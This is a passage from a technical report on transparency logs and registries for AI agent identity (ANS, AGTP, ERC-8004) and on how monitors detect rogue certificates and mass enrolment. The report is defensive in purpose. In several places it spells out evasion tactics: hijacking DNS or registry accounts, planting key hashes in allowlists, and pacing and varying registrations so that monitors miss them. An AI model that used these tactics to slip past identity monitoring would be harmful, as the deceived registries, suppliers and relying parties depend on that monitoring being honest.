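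This rule works well when somebody sells a domain, but it hurts the owner if the domain is stolen. Suppose an attacker takes over the DNS records of grocer.example for an hour and registers version 9.0.0 of the purchasing agent. The attacker passes the domain check and has a new provider number, so the registry revokes the supermarket's registration and accepts the attacker's.

The log then contains a revocation that the supermarket never requested and a registration with an unfamiliar provider number. The draft does not require the registry to notify the supermarket, so unless the supermarket is watching the log, it may not find out until suppliers start to refuse its agents. Once it regains control of its DNS records, it can register again, and the same rule will remove the attacker.

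The lookups that every ANS log must offer use the registration number, which the supermarket won't know for an entry it didn't create. To find such entries, it has to follow the full stream of events or rely on a search service that indexes events by domain.

An attacker who steals the supermarket's registry account would probably cause less disruption and be harder to notice. The attacker's registration would presumably have the supermarket's own provider number, so the registry would treat it as a routine update and leave both versions active. Clients that look up an agent through DNS choose the highest version number. According to GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents*, GoDaddy validates domains in its own customers' accounts by account number instead of using the ACME test. It also sets up the DNS records for these domains automatically, according to the developer documentation. An attacker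 targeting such a customer might need only the stolen account.

ANS has its own monitoring service, the Agent Integrity Monitor, but it checks for a different problem, a mismatch between an agent's live DNS records and Trust Card and what the registry logged. In the draft's example, a DNS record that should lead to a support agent's description leads to a file on a malicious site. The monitor publishes a signed report of the mismatch. The registry must not act on one monitor's report alone and must confirm the mismatch itself. It can then log a suppression, which tells search services to stop listing the agent until the problem is fixed.

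Suppression does not affect a client that already knows the agent's address. The monitor also treats the log as correct, so it detects no problem if an attacker registers the supermarket's domain and publishes DNS records that match the new entry.

### Several registries

Courtney and colleagues intend ANS to be an open market in which any organisation can run a registry and a log. An agent's domain name and version mean the same thing in every registry, but its registration number, its operator's provider number and the link to its previous version are unique only within the registry that assigned them.

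The rule against conflicting registrations therefore applies only within a single registry. Suppose the supermarket is registered with registry A, and the attacker who briefly controls its DNS records applies to registry B. B has no earlier registration to revoke and A never receives the application, so both registrations remain active. A client that follows the attacker's badge record will find a genuine entry in B's log and reach Gold. The supermarket will see the second registration only if it also reads B's log.

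The optional Legal Entity Identifier can link a company's registrations across registries, but an attacker can leave it out. The supermarket's best search term is its domain name, which it must look up in every log. On the web, browsers publish lists of the logs they trust, so a domain owner knows which ones to read. For ANS, Courtney and colleagues propose a central list of approved registries. Clients would install the root certificates of those registries together.

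That would give agents the weakness that DigiNotar exposed on the web, because the least careful registry would set the standard for all registries. Such a registry would be easy to set up with GoDaddy's open-source software. As of June 2026, its starter settings accepted any DNS records without checking them, and a working ACME test was still a planned improvement. These settings are for local testing, but anyone who put the registry online without changing them would produce a cryptographically valid log of names that nobody had verified.

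### One company on both sides

Courtney and colleagues say that if any one part of ANS is compromised, the other parts can detect it, except when the operators of a registry and a log collude. The risk is greatest when one company runs both, because it could register a false agent and log it with no independent check.

GoDaddy runs both. It also issues server certificates through its own public certificate authority and hosts DNS records for many of its customers. The three levels of checking are supposed to rely on certificate authorities, DNS and the log as separate sources of trust, but a customer who uses GoDaddy for all of these depends on one company. ANS lets operators reduce this dependence by using a certificate from another authority or a different DNS provider.

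The draft's main remedy is to publish the log's checkpoints somewhere its operator doesn't control. Snitker, who also works at GoDaddy, specifies how to do this on Hedera in *HCS-27 Standard*. Hedera is a public ledger, independent of GoDaddy, that orders and timestamps messages. Each message contains the log's size and root hash at the current and previous checkpoints. The entries and proofs stay off the ledger, and each message is limited to 1,024 bytes.

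Readers must reject a checkpoint if the log has shrunk or if the previous root it lists doesn't match the last checkpoint's root. These tests don't show that the log is append-only, because an operator could repeat the old root correctly and then post the root of a rewritten tree. To catch this, an auditor must request a consistency proof, which the operator supplies separately and might withhold. Snitker recommends that auditors check these proofs. Snitker also warns that an operator could publish conflicting series of checkpoints, so everyone needs to follow the same series.

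Putting the log's checkpoints on a ledger makes it hard to rewrite or backdate an entry, provided auditors are active. It also protects against someone who steals the log's signing key, because they cannot change checkpoints already on the ledger. It does much less against a dishonest operator who adds a false registration in the normal way, because the next checkpoint will include the false entry and the ledger will only show when it was added.

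The other remedy is to have different companies run the registry and the log. This would make it harder for the registry to hide a registration or change its date later. It would not reveal a false registration, because the log operator checks only the registry's signature and does not repeat the domain check. With either remedy, the supermarket still has to recognise an entry it did not request.

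### What a registration proves

ANS is supposed to record every change to an agent, but the operator has to report each one. Courtney and colleagues describe a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly replaces its AI model. The agent's certificate stays valid and its address stays the same. Unless the supplier registers a new version, the log continues to show the old one.

They therefore claim only that the design's mechanisms "prove which version was declared and when", and leave methods for proving which code is actually running to future work. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, goes further and says that ANS lets users verify whether an agent's "code and operational history remain authentic and unchanged". The draft does not support this claim for code. For operational history, the log records registrations and changes of status, but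 nothing about what the agent did.

The registration also gives little evidence of who has the private key today. It shows that somebody had a certificate for that key on the day of registration. The registry never handles private keys, so it can't detect whether anyone has copied one since. If the owner discovers a theft and revokes the certificate, the draft sets a target of five minutes for the private authority to publish the revocation.

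### The AGTP log

The Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), another proposal for communication between agents, does not require every agent to have a domain name. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) specifies its log. A governance platform, the company that issues an agent's identity, writes and signs a permanent origin document called the Agent Genesis. A 256-bit hash of this document is the agent's identifier. The agent may also have a certificate, which the platform can renew or revoke without changing the identifier.

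The platform must log the creation and revocation of an identity and the suspension, reinstatement or deprecation of an agent. Each entry contains the event type, the agent's identifier, the time, and the platform's address and signature. An entry for a new agent also includes the whole Agent Genesis. Later entries give the reason for the change and the agent's status before and after it.

Because the identifier is a hash, nobody can register a second agent under the same identifier. But a platform could issue a new document that claims to represent the same company, and its identifier would look unrelated to the first. Hood also makes certificate logging optional, so if a platform issued an attacker a second certificate for an existing agent, the log might not show it. An ANS registration, in contrast, always includes the certificates' fingerprints.

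The draft's procedure is circular. The platform is supposed to log the Agent Genesis document, add the resulting receipt to it, and then compute the agent's identifier from the finished document. But the log entry must already contain that identifier, and the log operator must check that it matches the document's hash, which changes when the platform adds the receipt. A workable version would have to leave the receipt out of the calculation.

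AGTP and ANS both use SCITT receipts. In GoDaddy's implementation of ANS, the receipt contains the logged event, and the one in its demonstration is 1,602 bytes long. An AGTP receipt, however, contains only the proof, so a client must fetch the entry separately.

AGTP's trust tiers also differ from the levels in ANS, because the platform assigns the tier when it registers the agent, while an ANS level depends on what the client checks. In a companion draft, Hood (2026) defines Tier 1 agents as verified, Tier 2 as vouched for by their organisation, and Tier 3 as experimental. An agent can reach Tier 1 through a domain check, a log entry, or a combination of domain control and ownership of a blockchain address.

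Hood treats a domain check and a log entry as equivalent, but they prove different things. A domain check shows that the agent's operator controls a particular domain. A log entry shows that the platform has published the agent's identity, but doesn't by itself show whether the platform checked who the operator was. A Tier 1 agent that qualified through a domain check may not appear in any log.

Only the platform can add entries to its log. Hood presents this as an advantage, since a dishonest agent cannot forge or omit records about itself. But it also makes the platform both issuer and log operator, which Courtney and colleagues identify as a weakness in ANS. ANS lets two companies divide these roles, while the AGTP draft requires one company to hold both. Hood acknowledges that a compromised platform could invent agents, refuse to log genuine ones, backdate entries or show different logs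 to different readers. Witnesses and independent monitors would help, but Hood leaves the rules for both to a later version. The draft also does not cover agents that move between platforms with separate logs.

### What is in use

ANS is the only one of these agent logs with a public service in operation. In EIN Presswire's *GoDaddy and HOL (Hashgraph Online) Propose Open Standards*, Scott Courtney, a GoDaddy vice president and lead author of the draft, says it has been in production since November 2025. GoDaddy's engineers estimate that connecting it to an existing service that manages over 100 million web certificates saved three months of work.

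In June 2026 the Linux Foundation announced plans to launch ANS as an open standard, with support from companies including Cloudflare, Cisco and Salesforce. The project now has a steering committee and software kits in three programming languages. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* still describes the published specifications as "drafts under active development". The live service may therefore differ from the drafts, as it already does on when the log entry appears.

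The April 2026 draft of ANS version 2 is an individual submission to the IETF that no working group has adopted, and it was due to expire on 15 October. The AGTP log draft has the same status, and its May version, still the latest in August, was due to expire on 27 November. Hood mentions an implementation but does not identify a public log that uses it. Snitker's checkpoint format is also a draft, and ANS does not require operators to use it.

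## How monitors find unauthorised credentials

A log stores evidence of unauthorised credentials, but monitors have to find it. If an issuer certifies an attacker's key under purchasing.grocer.example, the entry can go unnoticed for years unless a monitor reads it and recognises it as unauthorised. Most of what is known about how well monitors work comes from the web's certificate logs.

### From log entry to alert

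Every few minutes or hours, a monitor working for the supermarket fetches each log's latest checkpoint and downloads the entries added since its last check. The list of logs and their format both change. Let's Encrypt (2025) announced that from 30 November 2025 it would write only to a newer type of log, called a static log, and would shut down its old logs three months later. A monitor that could read only the old format would have missed any entries in the new logs.

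The monitor then checks that the log has only grown. It has every entry, so it can compute the root itself and doesn't need a consistency proof. Meller (2026), in *Add CertObserver to the list of monitors*, describes a new monitoring service that verifies the signature on the checkpoint, then compares the checkpoint's root with the one calculated from the downloaded entries.

Next, the monitor picks out the entries that concern the supermarket. A plain text search for purchasing.grocer.example would miss some of them. It would miss a wildcard certificate for *.grocer.example, which works for every name one level below grocer.example, and a certificate for PurChasing.Grocer.example, which browsers treat as the same name because they ignore capitalisation. It would miss certificates that contain a numerical internet address instead of a name. The monitor also has to merge duplicates, because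 an issuer may log both the pre-certificate and the final certificate, each in two or more logs.

Finally, the monitor compares what it has found with the supermarket's own list of the credentials it requested, and sends an alert about anything that isn't on the list.

Only the supermarket can supply that list, because an attacker's entry may look normal to everyone else. Red Sift's *High-Assurance Certificate Transparency Monitoring* (2026), by the security company's chief scientist, Ivan Ristić, recommends keeping an inventory of the certificates you control and treating every other one as suspect. Ristić advises this only for high-risk names because the inventory is hard to build. Different teams and outside suppliers order certificates in different ways, and a free issuer may not offer a list to import.

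A simpler rule, which needs no inventory, relies on a DNS record called a CAA record, in which a domain owner can name the authorities allowed to issue certificates for the domain. The rules for public certificates require every authority to check this record before issuing, so the owner can treat a certificate from any authority it doesn't name as unauthorised. Ristić counts 94 organisations that at least one of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla trusts to issue certificates, and most companies use only a few of them. The record doesn't help if the attacker deceives an authority that the supermarket uses. An extension limits issuance to one customer account at an authority, but in January 2026 Ristić knew of only one authority, Let's Encrypt, that officially supported it.

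Anyone may run a monitor, but few domain owners do. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) reports that in October 2018 the 88 known public logs contained 2.87 billion records, or nearly 16 terabytes, and that even the smallest useful selection of logs grew by about 28 gigabytes a day. Most owners therefore rely on a third party, which reads the logs for many customers and emails each one about its own names. The owner has to trust that service to leave nothing out. The sorted trees that Dahlberg and Pulls proposed would remove the need for this trust, but log operators would first have to add a field to their checkpoints.

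### Looking up a single entry

Monitors read every entry because a certificate log is not sorted by name. Key transparency, a related technique designed for encrypted messaging, uses sorted trees. Hicks describes one such system, CONIKS, which links each user to a public key.

If an agent registry worked this way, it would publish a new root each period, and the supermarket would request the entry for purchasing.grocer.example with a short proof that the entry belongs to that root. The supermarket would only need to check that it had generated the key in the entry, and would never have to read anyone else's entries. A supplier looking up the agent would get an entry and a proof against the same root, so a false key shown to the supplier would also be visible to the supermarket. The registry could still show them two different roots, so the witnesses or gossip that protect a log against split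 views would still be needed.

The supermarket would also have to check every period. A dishonest registry could insert a false key on Tuesday and restore the real one on Wednesday, and an owner who looked only on Monday and Thursday would miss it. A certificate log keeps its old entries, so a reader can catch up after a holiday.

The main difference is that if suppliers insist on the key directory, they will accept only the keys in a name's entry and reject certificates from any other issuer. On the web, any number of certificates for one name can be valid at once, and the owner must find them all. If the supermarket's fifty copies each had their own key, the directory entry would have to list all fifty, but the supermarket would still be comparing one entry with its own records.

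### How long detection takes

The time between the issue of a rogue credential and its discovery is a sum:

*D* = *M* + *P* + *R*

*M* is the merge delay, *P* is the time until the monitor next reads the log, and *R* is the time until somebody reviews the alert and decides that the credential is unauthorised.

Merge delays are usually much shorter than the 24-hour maximum for older logs. For *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency*, Korzhitskii, Nemec and Carlsson (2022) made 108,000 submissions to 45 logs during one week in June 2021. The median delay before an entry appeared was 6.4 minutes and the longest was 13 hours. Let's Encrypt's logs took a few seconds and Google's about a minute, while those of DigiCert, a large commercial authority, took almost 13 hours. John Schanck, replying to Valsorda (2026), in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, says that the maximum merge delay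 for static logs is usually one minute.

Suppose the supermarket's monitor reads an older log once a day and its staff take up to eight hours to deal with an alert. In the worst case, detection takes 24 + 24 + 8 = 56 hours, and a one-day credential would have expired long before then. With a static log and hourly polling, the worst case is about nine hours, eight of which are review.

Monitors can also lose access to a log while it continues to accept certificates. In September 2025, Andrew Ayer, founder of SSLMate, a company that sells monitoring, reported that two DigiCert logs had been returning errors to readers for at least 24 hours while still accepting submissions (Ayer, 2025, *Wyvern 2025h2 and Sphinx 2025h2 get-entries outage*). Browsers would accept the timestamps these logs had signed for tens of millions of certificates that monitors could not read.

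Log operators promise a limit only for *M*. If nobody watches, *R* has no limit at all.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

*Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Cloudflare, which operates logs and sells monitoring, dealt with unauthorised certificates for one of its own addresses.

Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses for millions of devices, has the internet address 1.1.1.1. A device has to reach its resolver before it can look up any names, so the resolver's certificate contains the address itself. Cloudflare had a proper certificate from DigiCert, but between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina CA, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve more for the same address without Cloudflare's permission.

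Fina said that it was testing its issuing system and that someone entered the addresses incorrectly. The certificates do look like tests, since they name a fictional organisation called TEST D.D. and most of the website names they contain, such as test11.hr, were not registered to anybody. But Fina signed them with its real key, made each valid for a year, and evidently did not check who controlled the names or the address.

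Fina revoked five of the certificates within about half an hour. The other seven stayed valid for between nine days and more than three months, and three of them were still valid when the story became public.

All twelve certificates were in the public logs. Cloudflare gives three reasons for missing them. Its monitoring system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Even if it had, the filtering was too weak for staff to keep up with reviewing the alerts by hand. And because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare had not switched them on for all its domains.

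Outsiders found the certificates instead. On 1 September 2025 somebody posted about them on Hacker News, a discussion site. Cloudflare received reports through its vulnerability programme on 2 and 3 September, but staff misjudged both. A message to a public mailing list on the morning of 3 September alerted Cloudflare, which replied 34 minutes later and contacted Fina, Microsoft and the European Union's trust service within another 45 minutes. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and by the next morning Fina had revoked those still valid.

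More than eighteen months had passed since the first certificate. The merge delay can account for at most a day or so of that, and for the rest of the time nobody with a reason to check had looked.

The certificates probably caused no harm. An attacker would have needed one of the private keys, a way to intercept traffic, and a victim whose device trusted Fina. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla did not. Fina said that the private keys never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare looked for signs that anyone had diverted traffic for 1.1.1.1 across the internet and found none, although it would have had no reliable way to detect an interception close to the user. It also called the detection lucky, because Fina could have issued the certificates without logging them, and most DNS software accepts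 unlogged certificates.

### What 5,000 agents do to the alerts

Two of Cloudflare's three failures were due to volume, which agents will increase. The CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities set the rules for web certificates, has voted to cut their maximum lifetime to 47 days by 2029. At that lifetime, the supermarket's parent company would need about 38,800 certificates a year (5,000 × 365 / 47) if it ran 5,000 agents, each with its own certificate. With one-day certificates, it would need about 1.8 million. These are minimums, because operators normally renew certificates before they expire.

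Suppose 0.1% of the certificates fail to match the company's list for innocent reasons. A team may have ordered one outside the usual system, or the company may have updated its list late. An issuer may also log a pre-certificate and never complete the order.

| Certificate lifetime | Certificates a year | False alerts at 0.1% | Review time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 days | about 38,800 | about 39 | 6.5 hours a year |
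| 1 day | about 1,825,000 | about 1,825 | 304 hours a year |

If an attacker obtains one certificate during the year, the real alert is one of 40 in the first case and one of about 1,800 in the second. Reviewers who have dismissed five false alerts a day for months will probably dismiss the real one too. To get back to 39 false alerts a year with one-day certificates, the company would have to cut its mismatch rate from one in a thousand to about one in 47,000.

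The 0.1% is an assumption. A company with a single automated ordering system might do far better, while one where many departments set up their own agents could do much worse. Carleton's account of how employees create agents suggests that this second arrangement will be common.

If the company only ever requests one-day certificates, it also knows that any longer-lasting certificate for its names is unauthorised. An attacker who wanted to blend in would have to request a new one-day certificate every day, leaving a log entry each time.

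### Matching the key instead of the certificate

Cloudflare's customers also received too many unhelpful alerts. Cloudflare emailed subscribers whenever a certificate for one of their domains appeared in a log, and by 2026 the service covered more than 650,000 domains. But Cloudflare issues and renews most of these customers' certificates, as often as every 60 days, so most of the emails were about its own routine work. One customer said they had stopped reading the alerts by the time they turned them off everywhere.

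Yang and Nakarikanti explain in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that this was awkward to fix because one Cloudflare system orders certificates, another reads the logs, and the alerting system could not tell which entries came from the ordering system. The alerting system already computed a fingerprint of each certificate's contents, which is the same for the pre-certificate and the final version. Having the ordering system save that fingerprint too would seem a natural fix.

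The issuer creates the pre-certificate and sends it to the logs but not to the ordering system, so the ordering system can compute the fingerprint only when the finished certificate arrives. If the alerting system reads the pre-certificate before then, it finds no match and sends a false alert.

Cloudflare uses the public key to recognise certificates it ordered, because the key exists before the order goes out. It generates a new key pair for every certificate, and the public key stays the same in the request, the pre-certificate and the final certificate. The ordering system now saves a SHA-256 hash of the public key before it requests the certificate. When an entry appears in a log, the alerting system hashes the key in the entry and alerts the customer only if that hash isn't in the saved list.

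This also suppresses alerts about orders the issuer abandoned halfway. Certificates that customers obtain elsewhere and upload to Cloudflare still trigger an alert, because Cloudflare did not generate their keys.

The filter works well against an attacker who deceives an issuer. The attacker needs a certificate for a key whose private half they hold, and that key's hash will not be on Cloudflare's list. They could copy one of Cloudflare's public keys from the log, but without the private key they could not sign a valid request or use a certificate issued for that key.

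Checking logged keys against a list of known key hashes fails if the attacker can write to the list. Suppose a supermarket's parent company adopts this method, and an attacker breaks into its ordering system. The attacker generates a key pair, adds the hash of the public key to the list and gets a certificate from any willing issuer. The log records the certificate correctly, but the monitor finds the hash on the list and sends no alert. The certificate would have stood out under the old system, but now it passes as routine even though nobody has tampered with the log or the monitor. Yang and Nakarikanti reason that a matching key must belong to Cloudflare because only Cloudflare has the private key, but this holds only if nobody else can add to the list.

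A stolen private key causes a similar problem. The thief could request a new certificate for the same key from another issuer, and the hash would match. The thief can already use the original certificate, but a new one would keep working after the original expired or the owner revoked it.

The company could store the issuer and an expiry date with each hash, so that each entry on the list covers one certificate, not every later certificate for the same key. It could let only the software that generates keys add to the list, and keep the list in an append-only log so that an attacker could not erase the evidence. It could also compare the number of hashes with the number of orders recorded in its accounts at each issuer, because an intruder in the ordering system may not be able to change those records.

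Agent logs make the method harder to apply, because ANS entries do not include the public key. Matching certificate fingerprints instead would reintroduce Cloudflare's timing problem, because under the ANS draft the supermarket receives its certificates only after the log entry appears. The supermarket could first match the domain and version number, which it chooses before it applies, and then check the fingerprints once the certificates arrive. But an attacker could use the expected version number, so the monitor would have to treat each match as provisional until the fingerprints are checked.

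### How much do third-party monitors miss?

All of this assumes that the monitor finds every relevant entry. Li and colleagues were the first to test this systematically. On 27 October 2018 they searched five monitoring services for certificates belonging to the 1,000 most popular websites. Nobody had a complete list, so they combined the five services' results, which contained 382,051 different certificates, and measured each service against the combined set.

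None of the five monitoring services found every certificate. Censys missed the fewest, at 12.6%, and Google's service missed the most, at 52.3%. The services missed far fewer certificates for less popular sites, and in one group of these Censys missed only 0.1%. All five found the certificate of every site that had only one. The owners with the most certificates therefore got the least complete results, and a company with thousands of agents would be among them.

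Ayer disputes these findings. In *Reliability of Monitors*, Kimura (2023) asked a mailing list about a later article that used the same data. Ayer replied that the researchers had read only the first page of multi-page results from SSLMate's service and had counted certificates that browsers would reject. Ayer added that they could not name a single valid certificate that was actually missing. Ayer has a commercial interest in the answer, but newer evidence partly supports the objection.

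That evidence comes from *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (2024) by Sun, Lin and colleagues, a team that includes several of the earlier researchers. They searched six services every day for 52 days in early 2020, using about 4,000 domains with 964,050 different certificates. Repeating the searches let them separate certificates that a service returned late or only on some days from those it never returned.

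| Service | Missing on at least one day | Never returned |
|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0% |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% |

Most of SSLMate's 32.2% came from two days when searches for two very large domains returned an error message. The rest were new certificates that SSLMate returned within two days. Sun and colleagues found no bugs in the service during the trial. An error message is much less dangerous than an incomplete answer, because the owner can see that something went wrong.

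Most of the other gaps had identifiable causes. Entrust returned at most 5,000 results per search. Facebook's service lost certificates between one page of results and the next, a bug that Facebook fixed in September 2020. Of the certificates that Google's service missed, 98% had lifetimes under 91 days, which is discouraging for anyone who plans to give agents short-lived certificates. (Google has since suspended the service.)

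Some of the bugs would have let an attacker hide a certificate. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, so looking up "www.facebook.com" would have missed a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm". Sun and colleagues did not find anyone exploiting the bugs this way. The receipts that Treitz and Künnemann propose would not reveal such a certificate to the domain's owner.

Monitors also took a long time to return some certificates. Google and SSLMate returned nearly all of their late certificates within 2 days, Facebook within 4, crt.sh within 6 and Censys within 15. Entrust took 34 days to return 99% of the new certificates that it found. Censys seems to have been faster a year later. Korzhitskii and colleagues found that in June 2021 its median time to find a new certificate was at most 24 hours for each of the eleven busiest logs, counting only certificates that it did find.

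More recent evidence comes mainly from the services themselves, and crt.sh, which had the fewest gaps in 2020, has had trouble keeping up. Its operator, the certificate authority Sectigo, acknowledged in *Backlog on monitored logs* (2025) that crt.sh had been significantly behind since the end of October 2024 and had paused reading two of the new static logs to catch up. In March 2025, a user reported in *New Certificates Not Displayed* (2025) that certificates issued 20 days earlier were still missing from one of its databases. In April, Stradling's *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* (2025) put the backlog for a single DigiCert log at about 90 million entries, because the log limited how fast crt.sh could read it, although SSLMate had no backlog for the same log. By May 2026, Sectigo's *Revamping crt.sh* (2026) described constantly overworked servers and database copies that froze almost daily.

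crt.sh is free, and Sectigo runs it on a best-effort basis. It is also the service that Cloudflare's own staff used to look up the Fina certificates.

An owner can protect itself by asking several services and comparing the answers. Sun and colleagues built a program, called a watcher, that does this automatically. In each round, it took 163 seconds and downloaded about 1.2 megabytes per domain. Checking 5,000 agent names one after another would take more than nine days, which is too slow for certificates that last one day.

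A single search for the parent domain would be quicker but could hit the limit on results. After Facebook repaired its service, it returned at most 10,000 certificates per search, oldest first, and a search for microsoft.com returned only expired ones. A company that issued 5,000 one-day certificates every day would reach that limit in two days. At that scale it would need a service that sends it each new entry as it appears, or its own monitor that reads the logs directly.

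## How mass enrolment shows in registration records

An inventory of your own certificates does not help you detect mass enrolment. A dishonest supplier who registers three hundred buying agents invents a new name for each, so no other company finds an unfamiliar entry under its own name. The supplier passes the domain check for each name, and the issuer certifies each key for the party that requested it, so all three hundred log entries are accurate.

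*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes the threat as "many distinct, individually-valid agent identities" under one adversary, who can register them at negligible cost. Unless the issuer enforces one identity per participant, as Douceur thought necessary, the supplier breaks none of the issuer's rules by registering three hundred agents. Each of their entries is correct, so a monitor has to compare entries with one another and estimate whether one operator is behind them.

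### What a common operator leaves behind

Most operators who register hundreds of agents use a script. It submits applications faster than separate customers would, often at regular intervals, and tends to reuse one description and change only the agent's name. The operator usually pays for the registrations from one card or wallet, and may put all the agents under one domain.

Every one of these clues also has an innocent cause, and a careful operator can avoid leaving most of them.

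| Clue | Honest cause | How an operator can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Many registrations in a short time | A company launches a fleet, or a platform registers its customers | Register a few agents a day |
| Regular spacing | Many customers run the same software on its default schedule | Randomise the times |
| One payer, wallet or domain | A platform pays for its customers | Use separate accounts, cards and domains |
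| Near-identical descriptions or numbered names | The platform supplies a template | Have a language model write a new description for each agent |

A monitor that relies on these clues will find honest fleets and careless attackers first. The supermarket has no reason to hide that it runs fifty purchasing agents, so it may register them all in one minute from one account as purchasing-01 to purchasing-50. The dishonest supplier has good reason to take the precautions in the right-hand column.

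Registries differ in which clues they make public. An ANS log entry contains the domain, the time and the provider number that the registry assigned, but not the payment details. If the supplier opens three hundred accounts and pays for them all with one card, only the registry can see the connection. Blockchain registries publish much more, including the wallet that paid for each registration, so most of the evidence on mass enrolment comes from them.

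### Five agents a day

Suppose a registry receives an average of about 100 registrations a day from customers who act independently. The daily count then follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or about 10 here, so most days bring between 80 and 120 registrations. The registry's monitor raises an alarm at 140, which ordinary customers would reach by chance only about once in thirty years.

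A supplier who registers 1,000 agents in one day pushes the count to about 1,100 and trips the alarm. If the supplier instead registers five a day for 200 days, the daily average rises from 100 to 105, and the chance of reaching the alarm threshold of 140 on any one day is about 1 in 1,560. Over the 200 days, the chance of at least one alarm is 12%. If an alarm did go off, only five of that day's 140 registrations would be the supplier's.

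The daily alarm fails because it forgets. Each day it compares one count with one limit and then starts again, although 200 slightly high days in a row are far stranger than one. A cumulative-sum test, which factories have long used to notice a machine drifting out of adjustment, keeps a running total of the excess:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 102.5)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of registrations on day *t*. Each day, the test subtracts 102.5 from *x*ₜ and adds the result to a running total, which resets to zero if it would go negative. The 102.5 is the normal average plus half of the five-a-day increase the test is meant to detect. If the first four days have 108, 97, 111 and 106 registrations, the total is 5.5, 0, 8.5 and then 12.

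In a normal period the total falls by 2.5 a day on average, so it keeps returning to zero. Once the supplier starts adding five agents a day, the total rises by 2.5 a day. With an alarm at a total of 100, a standard approximation gives one false alarm in roughly five years and an average delay of 37 days before the test detects the supplier. By then the supplier will have enrolled about 185 agents instead of 1,000.

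| Supplier's agents per day | Average delay before the alarm | Agents enrolled by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 days | about 140 |
| 5 | 37 days | about 185 |
| 2 | about 6 months | about 370 |
| 1 | nearly 18 months | about 520 |

A more patient supplier enrols more agents but takes much longer. The registry could tune the test to slower increases by subtracting less each day, but this would cause more false alarms or require a higher alarm level.

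The alarm shows only that registrations have risen, not which of the roughly 3,900 agents registered in those 37 days are the supplier's 185. Ordinary growth of 5% will also set off the alarm, because it adds the same number of registrations. If the registry responds by raising its baseline, the new baseline will include the supplier's five agents a day.

Counting registrations in smaller groups works much better if the supplier has left some clue to group by. Suppose the registry sorts its 100 daily registrations into 100 groups by payer or by wording, so that each group averages one a day. A group reaches six in one day by chance about once in four and a half years. If the supplier's five daily enrolments all fall into one group, that group will average six a day, and an alarm set at six will go off within about two days, after nine or ten enrolments. Across all 100 groups, however, there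 will be a false alarm roughly every 17 days. If the supplier varies the payers and the wording, the enrolments will not fall into one group, and the monitor will have to rely on the overall total.

### ERC-8004 and its first day

The arithmetic above assumes that customers arrive independently, but they do not in the best public data on agent registration, which comes from ERC-8004.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, August 2025) proposes a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that many independent computers maintain together. The standard is meant to help agents from different companies find and assess one another without an earlier relationship. It defines three registries, for identity, reputation and validation.

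The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, which a wallet owns and can transfer. A wallet is a key pair with an address, and anyone can create as many as they like. The token can link to a registration file, stored elsewhere, that gives the agent's name, description and services. In the reputation registry, any wallet can leave feedback on an agent unless the wallet belongs to that agent's owner or operator. The validation registry is meant for stronger checks on an agent's work, but had not appeared on the main networks by May 2026.

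Anyone who pays the transaction fee can register an agent without a company's approval, and the program that runs the registry adds the entry. Nobody can remove the entry from the blockchain or show different readers different versions, so an operator can't hide a registration as a dishonest log operator could. Anyone can see every agent, the wallet that owns it and the payment for its registration, but not who controls the wallets.

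The identity registry opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports that the first 10,000 agents registered within 7.7 hours, in 3,028 transactions. One transaction created 182 agents, enough on its own to trigger the alarm in the example. In total, 394 wallets owned the 10,000 agents, and the ten largest owners had 51.4% of them.

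Launch day was presumably the busiest day the registry will ever have, and it is a poor guide to a normal week. But it does show that the scale of enrolment depends heavily on the unit counted, since the same 7.7 hours produced 10,000 agents, 3,028 transactions and 394 owners. Liu reads the concentration as a sign that operators deployed agents in batches, but notes that the dataset's screening flags do not establish malice.

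Bursts make the cumulative-sum test much less sensitive. Suppose the registry still averages 100 registrations a day, but batches raise the standard deviation from 10 to 30. To keep false alarms at one in about five years, the alarm level has to rise from 100 to about 600. The test then takes about 180 days to detect the supplier adding five agents a day, who by then has registered around 900 of the 1,000 agents. Real surges can also last for several days, which would reduce sensitivity further. A registry can recover some of the lost sensitivity by counting each batch as a single event, which would make a supplier who registers agents one by one stand out a little more.

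### 173,473 agents on three blockchains

The most thorough measurement so far is *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (June 2026). Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration and piece of feedback on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the protocol's start to 13 May 2026. They also tried to download each agent's registration file and examined payments made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services in a digital currency tied to the dollar.

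One count found 173,473 agents, with 32,343 on Ethereum, 90,145 on BNB Smart Chain and 50,985 on Base. On Ethereum, 2.6% of the registration transactions created 48.3% of the agents. If each of the remaining transactions registered one agent, that 2.6% consisted of about 450 batches averaging 35 agents each.

Very few of these agents appear to do anything. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared at least one service, and a declared service need not be running. On Ethereum, 53% of the agents never had a link to a file. Xiong and colleagues also sorted the agents by how complete their files were and whether the owner did anything after setting them up. They classed 49.5% as empty, 47.0% had reasonable files that nobody touched again, and 0.9% appeared to be maintained.

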